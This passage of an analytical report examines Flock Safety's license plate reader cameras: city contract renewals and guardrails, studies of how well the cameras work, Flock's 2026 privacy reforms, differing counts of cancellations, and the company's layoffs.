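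Police chief Ron Bacy asked the council to renew the contract only if it also adopted an amendment with what he called "guardrails". Officers must give a reason for each search, and the system's administrator reviews its use every month. The police are leaving Flock's national network and will share data only with agencies they have approved, which numbered 109 on the day of the vote. *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback* (Siatkowski, 2026) reports that only the city can decide to share data with federal agencies. The retention period falls from 30 days to seven, although a city memo two weeks earlier had proposed no change.

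Freeman called the amendment a start but objected that the guardrails were "Flock's own settings". He is largely right, because the seven-day limit is Flock's default and the company already had a word filter and an audit tool. Still, a city that writes a setting into its contract has grounds to complain if the setting changes, and a clause like that would have been useful to Mountain View.

The reviews are also internal to the police department. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, argue in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, that plate readers need outside auditors. They point out that the FBI has long audited agencies that use its databases and can cut off those that break the rules.

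The council must approve any expansion that costs more than $50,000. At $3,000 a camera, the police could add 16 without a vote, though the city says it plans to buy none. The rule doesn't cover private cameras. Bacy said there were more than 100 of these in the city, which is more than the police have, and confirmed to Hamon that his officers could review data from them.

The council will vote on the contract every year, which is probably its best safeguard, but a "no" in August might have come too late to stop the renewal. The previous term ended on June 30, seven weeks before the vote, and officers kept using the system. Oklahoma City Free Press' *City to vote on sweeping 'guardrails' for Flock cameras* reported that the contract has Flock's usual clause, which renews it automatically unless the city gives 30 days' notice. If the clause still applies, the city would have to give notice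 by May 31, 2027, to leave at the end of the current term.

Bacy also cited two federal rulings as proof that the department's use of the cameras was constitutional. Six weeks later, Judge Hill reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Kyle*.

### Other places that renewed

The council in Jefferson City, Missouri, renewed its agreement for 21 cameras the evening before Oklahoma City's vote, with one member opposed (Kaminski, 2026, *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). The city had used the cameras for less than a year. Carrollton, Texas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras on September 15, less than three weeks after Governor Abbott cut off state money for Flock. Residents objected to the cost as well as the surveillance (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Carrollton renews Flock camera contract despite resident concerns*). Harris County, which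 includes Houston, had renewed in May for just under $869,000 (Jones, 2026, *Harris County renews flock cameras amid concerns over potential privacy and misuse*).

Some councils kept Flock's cameras while considering other suppliers. In July, Cleveland's council voted 9 to 6 to extend its contract for about 100 cameras by six months instead of a year, and barred outside agencies from the data unless they have a warrant, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). The council president, Blaine Griffin, called the extension a "transition opportunity" to look at other suppliers, and the council now plans to vote on an Axon contract. The council in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, voted 3 to 2 to keep eight of its ten Flock cameras and try two from Axon, according to Thompson's *City Council Votes 3-2 to Continue ALPR Program* (2026).

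### Flock's national figures

Flock makes much larger claims than any city. In *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), it says its technology supported more than 1 million investigations and incidents in 2025 and helped locate more than 10,000 missing people. It also estimates that its technology assisted in 20 percent of the cases police solved in places that have it. Flock based these figures on a survey, which it calls a census, of about 700 law enforcement agencies. One million investigations and incidents would average about 1,400 per surveyed agency, or about 200 per police customer if Flock scaled the answers up to all of its more than 5,000 police customers.

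Flock Safety scaled up an earlier survey in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024), estimating that police used its products to solve more than 700,000 crimes a year. The company says it surveyed customers from April to June 2023 and combined their answers with FBI crime data. It then used regression, a statistical method that tries to separate the influence of several factors, and applied the result to all its customers. The sample was 123 agencies, according to the trade publication Security Informed.

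The 2024 headline is hard to believe. If 700,000 is 10 percent of reported crime, Americans reported about 7 million crimes. US police solve fewer than one in five reported crimes, so they would have solved at most 1.4 million. Flock would have had a part in at least half of those, at a time when many police departments did not have its cameras. The company may have counted offenses that the usual FBI totals leave out, but then the 10 percent would be wrong. The newer estimate of 20 percent is a more modest claim than it looks because it covers only solved crimes in places with Flock.

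Flock's analysts also concluded that a typical agency that added one camera per officer could expect a 9.1 percent increase in its clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve. A department with 100 officers would need 100 more cameras, which would cost about $300,000 a year. If the increase is relative, a department that had been solving 20 percent of crimes would then solve about 22 percent. This assumes the cameras caused the difference. Departments that buy many cameras may also have more detectives, or a chief who cares more about solving burglaries, and a comparison between departments can't fully separate these effects.

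### What "played a role" means

A count of cases in which a camera played a role includes both cases that police would have solved anyway and cases that might have gone unsolved without the camera. In one robbery, for example, a witness might write down the plate number, and the detective could find the owner in the state's registration records. If a Flock search then shows that the car passed a camera near the shop, the scan is useful evidence, but the police already had their suspect. In another robbery, the only witness might remember a gray sedan with a roof rack, and the search could give the detective the first plate number to work with.

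The same problem affects the other totals. Many missing people come home on their own, and many stolen cars turn up abandoned. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* credits the technology with helping police recover 154 stolen vehicles, clear 244 cases and find seven missing people in about 18 months. It calls the cost of about $75,000 a year "minimal" compared with the results. The comparison is fair only if police would have achieved few of those results without the cameras. The city also notes that some or all of its answers come from Flock.

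A camera can also contribute to a flawed investigation. In September 2025, a Flock camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, correctly recorded a truck like Chrisanna Elser's around the time someone stole a package nearby. An officer treated the scan as enough to issue her a summons and declined to look at her dashcam footage. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the police dropped the case, according to *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, an article from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank.

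To measure the cameras' effect on crime, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without them. The best way is to choose at random which places get plate readers and compare crime there with crime in the other places. Otherwise, researchers can compare how crime changed in places that bought cameras with how it changed in similar places that did not.

### Recovered cars

Plate readers help police find more stolen cars when officers are out looking for them. In an experiment in Mesa, Arizona, more than a decade ago, a four-officer squad patrolled streets chosen for their car thefts. The officers used car-mounted plate readers on randomly selected routes and checked plates by hand on the others. With the readers, they checked eight to ten times as many plates and recovered twice as many vehicles.

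It is less clear whether fixed cameras help police recover more stolen cars across a whole city. Mourtgos and Adams produced the first large study of these cameras in August 2026. Flock gave them the month in which each of 216 police agencies turned on its first camera, between 2017 and 2023. They compared the crime data those agencies reported to the FBI with data from agencies without cameras. City Journal reports 1,800 comparison agencies of similar size, while the Reason Foundation reports 3,108, perhaps because the working paper uses more than one group. Flock did not pay for the research, according to its own *Independent Study* (2026).

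Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars that owners got back. For recovered cars, the typical wait fell by a little over six hours, which matters to someone who needs a car to get to work. They explain that a camera helps only if the stolen car passes it with a readable plate, the plate is already on a hot list, and an officer is free to respond. Owners find many of the other cars themselves, or someone finds them abandoned or crashed. Many of the 1,280 vehicles on Oklahoma City's list would therefore probably have been recovered without the cameras, a few hours later.

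An older report, *Automated License Plate Readers* (2021) from the Independent Institute, another think tank, is much more negative. It analyzed 16 years of vehicle theft figures from Piedmont, California, a small city with many plate readers, and found little statistical evidence that the readers helped recover cars. It also reported that fewer than 0.3 percent of hits became investigative leads, but that is a poor measure of the cameras' value because one wanted car can produce many hits, as it did in Los Angeles. The report covered only one city and had no random assignment to rule out other explanations.

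### Solved crimes

The most detailed study of solved cases, Koper and Lum's *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (2019), compared how likely detectives were to close a case, and how soon, before and after Charlotte, North Carolina, installed nearly 100 fixed license plate readers. Detectives solved more car thefts and robberies afterwards, especially where there were many readers. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once Koper and Lum adjusted for other differences between the cases, so it could have been chance. Charlotte had also opened a real-time crime center and had many ordinary surveillance cameras, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the readers.

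Mourtgos and Adams found that the number of car thefts police solved with an arrest rose by about 16 percent in the year after the cameras went live. But arrests had begun to rise in the months before. The two researchers point out that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft. The cameras therefore probably account for only part of the increase.

Even the full effect would leave most car thefts unsolved. Nationally, police solved 8.2 percent of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023. At that rate, police in a city with 1,000 reported thefts a year would solve 82 by arrest, and a 16 percent increase would raise that to about 95.

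Clearance rates can also rise without more arrests. South Dakota's rate for stolen vehicles rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*. Thefts fell by 468, or 27 percent, which implies a drop from about 1,730 to 1,270, so police solved roughly 200 in each year. A city that credits its new cameras with a higher clearance rate should also report the number of arrests.

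No study of this quality has tested the claims that matter most to Oklahoma City's police, which are about murders, rapes and kidnappings. The closest is a 2025 evaluation in Atlantic City, New Jersey, by John Shjarback and James Sarkos. Police there solved a larger share of shootings after the city expanded its camera network, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. Cities have far fewer murders than car thefts, so an effect on murder cases is much harder to detect. The cameras may be helping more than these studies can show.

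### Prevented crimes

Early experiments found that plate readers did not prevent car theft. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University chose 30 high-crime areas in two jurisdictions and randomly assigned 15 of them to patrols with plate readers. Neither overall crime nor car theft fell detectably during the patrols or in the following 30 days. In the Mesa experiment, thefts didn't fall on the routes with readers, although officers there recovered more cars. Thefts did fall for a while on the routes where officers checked plates by hand, according to the Reason Foundation. Thieves may have been more likely to notice officers visibly checking plates than a passing patrol car. Both experiments tested a few patrol cars for short periods, not cameras that record a road all day.

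Later studies of other systems gave conflicting results. In Buffalo, New York, Andrew Wheeler and Scott Phillips studied roadblocks equipped with plate readers. They found less violent crime nearby in a simple before-and-after comparison, but more when they adjusted for the seasons. In Atlantic City, shootings, car thefts and property crime all fell after the plate reader network grew. But the city had started another crime-fighting program in the same month, and the study had no comparison area.

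The 2026 study of 216 agencies provides the best evidence so far that fixed cameras prevent crime. Car thefts fell by about 11 percent in the first year, relative to agencies without cameras. Because car theft surged across the country after 2019, a relative reduction could occur even where thefts rose. For example, if thefts rose 20 percent in the comparison towns and 7 percent in the towns with cameras, that would count as an 11 percent reduction. According to Flock's summary, the effect was concentrated in places that had the most car theft to begin with.

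Mourtgos and Adams checked whether something else was reducing crime in those towns. Other property crime did not fall in the same way, so a better local economy or a change in reporting is an unlikely explanation. The check is less useful for ruling out a police campaign against car theft, which their arrest figures suggest, because a campaign would also reduce car theft without affecting burglary. If a department bought cameras during such a campaign, the data would look the same whether the cameras or the extra detectives had deterred the thieves. The cameras probably prevent some thefts, but the 11 percent estimate may be too high. It would also be too high if thieves moved to towns without cameras.

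The study did not examine violent crime. It also does not show how many cameras a town should buy, because it measures the effect from the month an agency turned on its first camera. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* lists reasons results may differ between cities, including where the cameras are placed, how often the police update their hot lists, and whether officers are allowed to chase a suspect.

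These findings also bear on how long police should keep scans. Alerts for stolen cars work even under New Hampshire's three-minute limit. Longer storage mainly helps detectives who search past scans, and researchers have measured that benefit least. Bacy told the council that a seven-day limit would not hinder investigations. If he is right, the department gained little from keeping scans for 30 days instead of seven.

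### The best individual cases

Averages can hide individual cases in which a camera was decisive. Early on a Monday in August 2026, a driver in Oklahoma City hit and killed Roxanne Mohler, who was riding a scooter. By Wednesday, police had arrested a suspect on a charge of second-degree murder. According to the arrest affidavit, they used Flock's network to find him. Plate readers are most obviously useful in hit-and-runs, because the driver may have no connection to the victim and the car is often the only lead.

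In a presentation to Houston officials, Flock Safety (2025) cited the arrest in Beverly Hills, California, of a man suspected of killing four people in November 2023. The police had a description of the suspect's vehicle after three homeless men were shot, and Flock says its cameras led to the arrest. If that is accurate, the cameras may have prevented another killing, which a count of solved cases would not include.

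Cleveland council member Michael Polensek argued for the cameras by saying he never wanted to explain to a family who had lost someone that the police "couldn't track who did it". Car theft statistics don't address that concern. But a council also has to consider what the same money would achieve elsewhere, and whether the police could have found the suspect with doorbell video or a phone record instead. Researchers have not yet answered either question well.

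### Who gains and who gets stopped

Cleveland's vote split mostly between the East and West Sides. Most East Side members supported the extension, often citing violence in their wards, while five of the six members who voted no represent the West Side. Tanmay Shah, one of the five, worried about immigration agents using the cameras and rejected the idea that protecting immigrants comes "at the cost of our black residents". Stephanie Howse-Jones, the only East Side member to vote no, wanted the city to spend more on preventing crime.

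The benefits and the risks may fall on the same people. If the cameras reduce theft most where it is worst, residents of those areas gain the most, but they are also scanned the most if police concentrate cameras there. In a neighborhood with three times as many cameras as another, residents who drive equally often would be scanned about three times as often. They would also face about three times as many chances of being pursued by an officer because of a misread plate or an outdated hot list entry.

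Oklahoma City Free Press reports that the only use of plate readers mentioned in Oklahoma law is catching uninsured drivers. Using cameras to enforce insurance requirements would probably fall hardest on people who can't afford insurance. The city says its Flock cameras are not designed to issue citations.

Mourtgos and Adams counted thefts, arrests and recoveries, so their study can't show whether the cameras lead police to stop some groups more than others. The scans can't show it either, since the city says its readers don't photograph drivers. A researcher would need a record of each stop that began with an alert, including the driver's race and the outcome. They would also need a good estimate of who drives past the cameras, because the drivers on a neighborhood's main road can be quite different from its residents. Los Angeles only decided in July 2026 to record such stops in a standard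 way.

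## Flock's reforms, the count of cancellations and the job cuts

On August 13, five days before Oklahoma City renewed its contract, Flock announced new rules for police who use its network. Langley (2026) described them in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Nine days earlier, The Washington Post had published its investigation of officers who tracked people they knew. "We've listened," Langley said, according to Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails*. He told the BBC that he used to doubt whether a private company should decide matters such as how long police keep data, according to *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), a post on the EFF's Deeplinks blog.

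Some of the changes are mandatory and others are only defaults or options. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, Associated Press, 2026) reports that police have until January 1, 2027, to adopt the mandatory ones, so it is too early to judge how well those rules work.

### The seven-day default

Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but only for new police customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). The more than 5,000 agencies already using the system keep their current period unless they choose to change it, as do businesses and homeowner associations.

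Flock's recommendation is "not legally binding," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino (2026) in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*. It may still have influenced some customers, such as Oklahoma City, which switched to seven days when it renewed.

Langley justified the one-week period by writing that police look back no further than that in over 90 percent of searches without a full plate number. He gave no figure for searches by full plate number, which trace a known driver's past movements. In a statement quoted by the ACLU (2026), Flock gave roughly the same percentage for all searches, so it is unclear how often police look further back.

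For investigations that take longer, Flock promised a feature called Evidence Mode within weeks, free to customers who adopt the seven-day period. The ACLU, which recommends keeping scans for no more than 48 hours, said the shorter default might be a step in the right direction but that Evidence Mode could undo it. Langley described a detective preserving specific scans as evidence, but a Flock statement quoted by the ACLU says the system preserves data whenever "a search is tied to a case number".

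Because Flock is also making case numbers mandatory, almost every search could preserve its results under the broader version. If a detective searched for gray sedans near a burglary and got 200 cars, the scans of at least 199 uninvolved drivers could be kept longer than the seven days. In the ACLU's worst case, the system would keep everything a search covers, not just the results. Langley's version would avoid most of this if detectives preserve only what they need.

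Deeplinks calls the new default the most consequential of the reforms, partly because Flock has charged some customers extra for longer storage, so a town that wants 30 days of storage may have to pay more. The EFF also asked what would stop Flock from reversing course. Nothing in the announcement prevents that, whereas only legislators can lift a legal limit like New Hampshire's three minutes.

### Audits, lockouts and case numbers

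Flock is requiring every police customer to turn on Audit Assistance, its tool for flagging unusual searches, by the end of the year. It is also adding an automatic lockout that suspends an officer's access if the officer's searches meet its criteria for abnormal behavior. Access stays suspended until the agency's administrator has reviewed the searches. The lockout could have cut short cases like the one in Shively, Kentucky, where an officer allegedly misused the system for months.

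The lockout is less useful when an administrator misuses the system, because he might be able to approve his own searches. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that an IT employee of the University of Georgia's police, who had administrative access to Flock, ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife.

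The opposite risk is that legitimate searches get flagged. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, some of which turned out to belong to homicide investigations and other legitimate work. Software that looks for similar patterns will probably make similar mistakes, which could lock a detective out in the middle of a case.

Langley wrote that recent reviews had been linked to the arrests of several officers. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees that week and said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function. The ACLU called for an independent evaluation because nobody knows what share of violators the tool catches. The Institute for Justice (2026) objected that the people reviewing the flagged searches may not have time. It said it had found this problem in Norfolk, where the auditors were understaffed.

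Case numbers have been an option since July 2025 and will also become mandatory by the end of the year. An officer will have to enter a code from the department's records system that links the search to a case before running it. Officers can skip this step in an emergency, but Flock will flag the search for the administrator. Langley conceded to the BBC that the ACLU and the EFF had been right to ask for the rule: "I think it should be required."

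The EFF answered that it had always wanted more than a case number. It thinks police should need a judge's warrant to search past scans of a particular vehicle. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, who represents the drivers suing Norfolk, called the reforms "window dressing" because officers would still decide whom to search for.

The ACLU objected that officers had easily got past Flock's earlier requirement to give a reason. A case number is somewhat harder to fake, since a supervisor can look it up. But the sheriff's office in Albany County, New York, already required one when an investigator there allegedly tracked her ex-girlfriend. Langley did not say whether the software will check that a number belongs to a real case. Even if it does, an officer could enter the case number of a real burglary to search for an ex's plate.

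### Filters, security and accuracy

Cities can now also choose the offenses for which other agencies may search their cameras. In Langley's example, a city lets a neighboring agency search for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent criminals but blocks searches related to immigration enforcement. The filter is optional, and Flock said businesses and homeowner associations would get it later in 2026.

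The ACLU said this was "not new" and pointed to a search filter from June 2025 that officers had easily evaded. This criticism is only partly fair, because a town can now set its own limits without waiting for a state law. But the ACLU is right about the main weakness, which is that officers can still enter a false offense.

The security changes drew less criticism. Since the beginning of August, Flock has required multifactor authentication for all users, including the roughly 3 percent of police customers who had not been using it. Flock also hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to review its products and promised to publish a summary in September. Researchers can now report flaws through an official program and get credit for them. Flock also rewrote its terms of use to prohibit customers from using its services to harass or stalk anyone, according to TechSpot (2026). Officers who stalk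 people are already breaking their departments' rules and often the law, so the new terms probably won't deter many of them.

Flock left its transparency portals voluntary. Langley wrote that more than 1,500 agencies had published one, which is less than a third of Flock's police customers, and asked the others to "please, turn it on".

He also defended the cameras' accuracy, writing that the system withholds doubtful readings and checks both the plate and the state before it alerts officers. He said there were fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. At that rate, 1,011 misreads would take more than 110 million alerts, but police in Roseville, California, found that many among 1,427 alerts. Roseville's cameras were older, but the gap is probably mainly because Flock's figure counts only errors that people report. An officer who sees that an alert is wrong can ignore it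 without reporting it.

On December 2, Flock said it would launch another product within weeks to combine the "efficacy" of its plate readers with "even stronger guardrails against abuse", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Flock To Cut 28% of Workforce Amid AI 'Surveillance State' Backlash* (2026). The company did not explain how the guardrails would work. It announced them before the August rules had fully taken effect, which suggests its leaders did not expect those rules to satisfy critics.

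### Why the totals differ

No government counts the places that have dropped the cameras, so news reports rely on campaigners and journalists. The Institute for Justice (2026) publishes a database. TechSpot reported a count by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. Common Dreams used one from the campaign site Ban Flock Cameras, and Rankin and Lauer used one from DeFlock. These totals range from about 50 to 284, and NPR's February count is even lower.

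| Count | Starts | What it includes | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | January 2025 | Cancelled Flock contracts and deactivated cameras | At least 30 (February 2026) |
| DeFlock | January 2026 | Cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts and deactivated cameras | More than 50 (mid-August 2026) |
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 | Terminated Flock contracts | 82 (May 2026) |
| Secure Justice | 2021 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock | 214 (late August 2026) |
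| Institute for Justice | January 2025 | Contracts with any supplier that governments cancelled or did not renew, without pauses or changes of supplier | 284 (October 22, 2026) |

Most of the gap between 82 and 214 comes from new cases in the three months between the two counts. The counts nearly agree for the years before 2026, with 43 cases in Ban Flock Cameras' list and 49 in Secure Justice's. Secure Justice then counted 165 in the first eight months of 2026, including 90 in August, four times as many as in July. The May figure was therefore already badly out of date when an article quoted it in late August.

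DeFlock's total includes suspensions and rejected proposals, so it should be higher than Secure Justice's for the same months. But Secure Justice had counted about 75 cases by the end of July, while DeFlock's reported total two weeks later was "more than 50". DeFlock's volunteers may have missed some cases, or the reporters may have given a cautious minimum.

The institute counts only governments that gave up a contract without replacing the cameras, so its rules also exclude Denver and Reno, which switched from Flock to Axon. Its count is a better test of opposition to plate readers in general, but Secure Justice's figure is a better guide to Flock's losses.

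None of the totals accounts for the size of each loss. The institute counts El Paso, with its 150 cameras, the same as Milwaukee County, which voted to remove the cameras from its parks. Plano, Texas, is on the list because officials disabled its cameras after Governor Abbott cut off state money. The database also has at least one duplicate, since the city of Newburgh, New York, appears in both September and October.

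The institute lists at least 59 cases for September and 30 for the first 22 days of October. If October's pace continued, the institute's total passed 300 in early November, around the time of the votes in League City and York. A total of 300 would be about 6 percent of Flock's police customers, but ten times the number NPR counted in February.

Each cancellation also makes the system slightly less useful to the remaining users. Brian Hofer, who directs Secure Justice, argued that police have fewer places to search as the network shrinks. In October the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing the city's contract, calling the cameras "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them.

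### The ten-to-one claim

Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki told reporters that in 2026 new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by "approximately 10 to one", according to TechSpot. Langley had made a similar claim to Gioino in August. Flock did not disclose how many customers it had added.

If Secure Justice's count of 165 departures is the right comparison, Flock would have had to sign about 1,650 new cities in eight months to keep a ratio of ten new cities for each departure. It would have needed 900 in August alone.

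Adding 1,650 cities and losing 165 would mean a net gain of about 1,500. Terlecki said that more than 5,000 communities use Flock, which would put the total at the start of the year around 3,500, but Flock already had cameras in more than 4,000 cities in 2024. The claimed gain fits better with the figure of more than 6,000 municipalities in the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network*. Both totals are rounded and may count different things, so this rough comparison can't settle whether the claim is accurate.

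If Flock counts as "nonrenewals" only contracts that customers allowed to expire, it leaves out most of its recent losses. Of the institute's 30 cases in October, 21 are early terminations, in which the government left before its contract ended. Flock also might not count a city as lost until its contract ends. Richmond decided in October 2026 to leave, but its contract runs until July 2027.

To check the claim, outsiders would need the number of city customers at the start of 2026 and now, and every gain and loss in between, including early terminations. They would also need to know whether a free trial counts as a partnership. The number of cameras gained and lost would be even more informative, because ten new towns with four cameras each would not offset the loss of El Paso's cameras.

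### Growth and job cuts

Investors valued Flock at $3.5 billion in February 2022 and $7.5 billion in March 2025. In April 2026 the company told Gioino it had raised another $500 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, an increase of only 11 percent in about a year. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) puts the valuation at $8.4 billion. Flock's annual recurring revenue, the yearly income from its current subscriptions, passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. Investors were therefore valuing the company at more than 16 times that revenue, which makes sense only if they expect it to keep growing quickly.

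By August, over half of Flock's new revenue came from products other than plate readers. On a podcast that month, Langley said drones were probably the company's fastest-growing business and made up just under half of its forward-looking revenue, according to TechRadar's *Flock CEO says drones are 'probably our fastest growing business'*.

Flock's first large job cuts came in October. Reuters reported that the company planned to cut about 18 percent of its staff, according to Slashdot's *AI Surveillance Startup Flock To Cut Several Hundred Jobs Amid Backlash* (2026). Flock offered employees money to leave voluntarily, and about 270 of roughly 1,600 left, according to Wilkins's *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* (2026).

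On December 2, Flock told its remaining employees that it would lay off another 28 percent. Primack first reported that this would affect more than 350 people. *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce* (Wenk, 2026) cites a state filing that puts the number at 391 of 1,409 employees, which would leave about 1,020. Adding the 270 who left in October to the 1,409 suggests that Flock had started with nearly 1,700 people, not 1,600. Either way, it shed almost four in ten jobs in about two months. Those laid off get at least nine weeks' pay, plus two weeks for each year of service.

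In their message to staff, Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd attributed the layoffs to "slower growth in 2026" and the need to manage costs. Flock had already cut spending on software, travel and events. The founders called the past year the company's most challenging and wrote that "some of these challenges are industry-wide, and some are specific to Flock", but they did not explicitly blame the backlash. Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, reads these comments as a tacit acknowledgment of the controversy.

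They did not say which challenges they meant, but recent events fit both descriptions. Florida's ban on state highways applies to every manufacturer, while Abbott's spending order mentioned only Flock.

The lost contracts alone are probably too small to explain the cuts. If Flock's 120,000 cameras were spread evenly over 5,000 police agencies, each agency would have 24 and pay about $72,000 a year. Losing 284 such customers would cost Flock about $20 million, or 4 percent of its recurring revenue. The real figure could be well above or below that, depending on how many cameras those places had. The backlash may have hurt Flock more by discouraging new customers, slowing its growth. But Flock may also have hired for growth that it would not have achieved even without the backlash, and it has not published the accounts that outsiders would need to judge this.

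Flock may not find it easier to sell to local governments soon. In Georgia, its home state, 51 percent of voters in an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll this fall opposed police use of surveillance cameras and 43 percent supported it. More Democrats than Republicans were opposed, but Wenk reports that the issue cut across party lines.

The founders promised to explain to staff how they intend to "accelerate growth in 2027". Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* lists drones, responsible use of plate readers and community safety as the priorities. ABC News reports that Flock will run its drone business, Aerodome, as an independent brand with its own engineers, but Primack reports that the company is merging the drone team into its wider product group. Privacy groups already object that police could misuse the drones too. Flock also plans products unrelated to crime.
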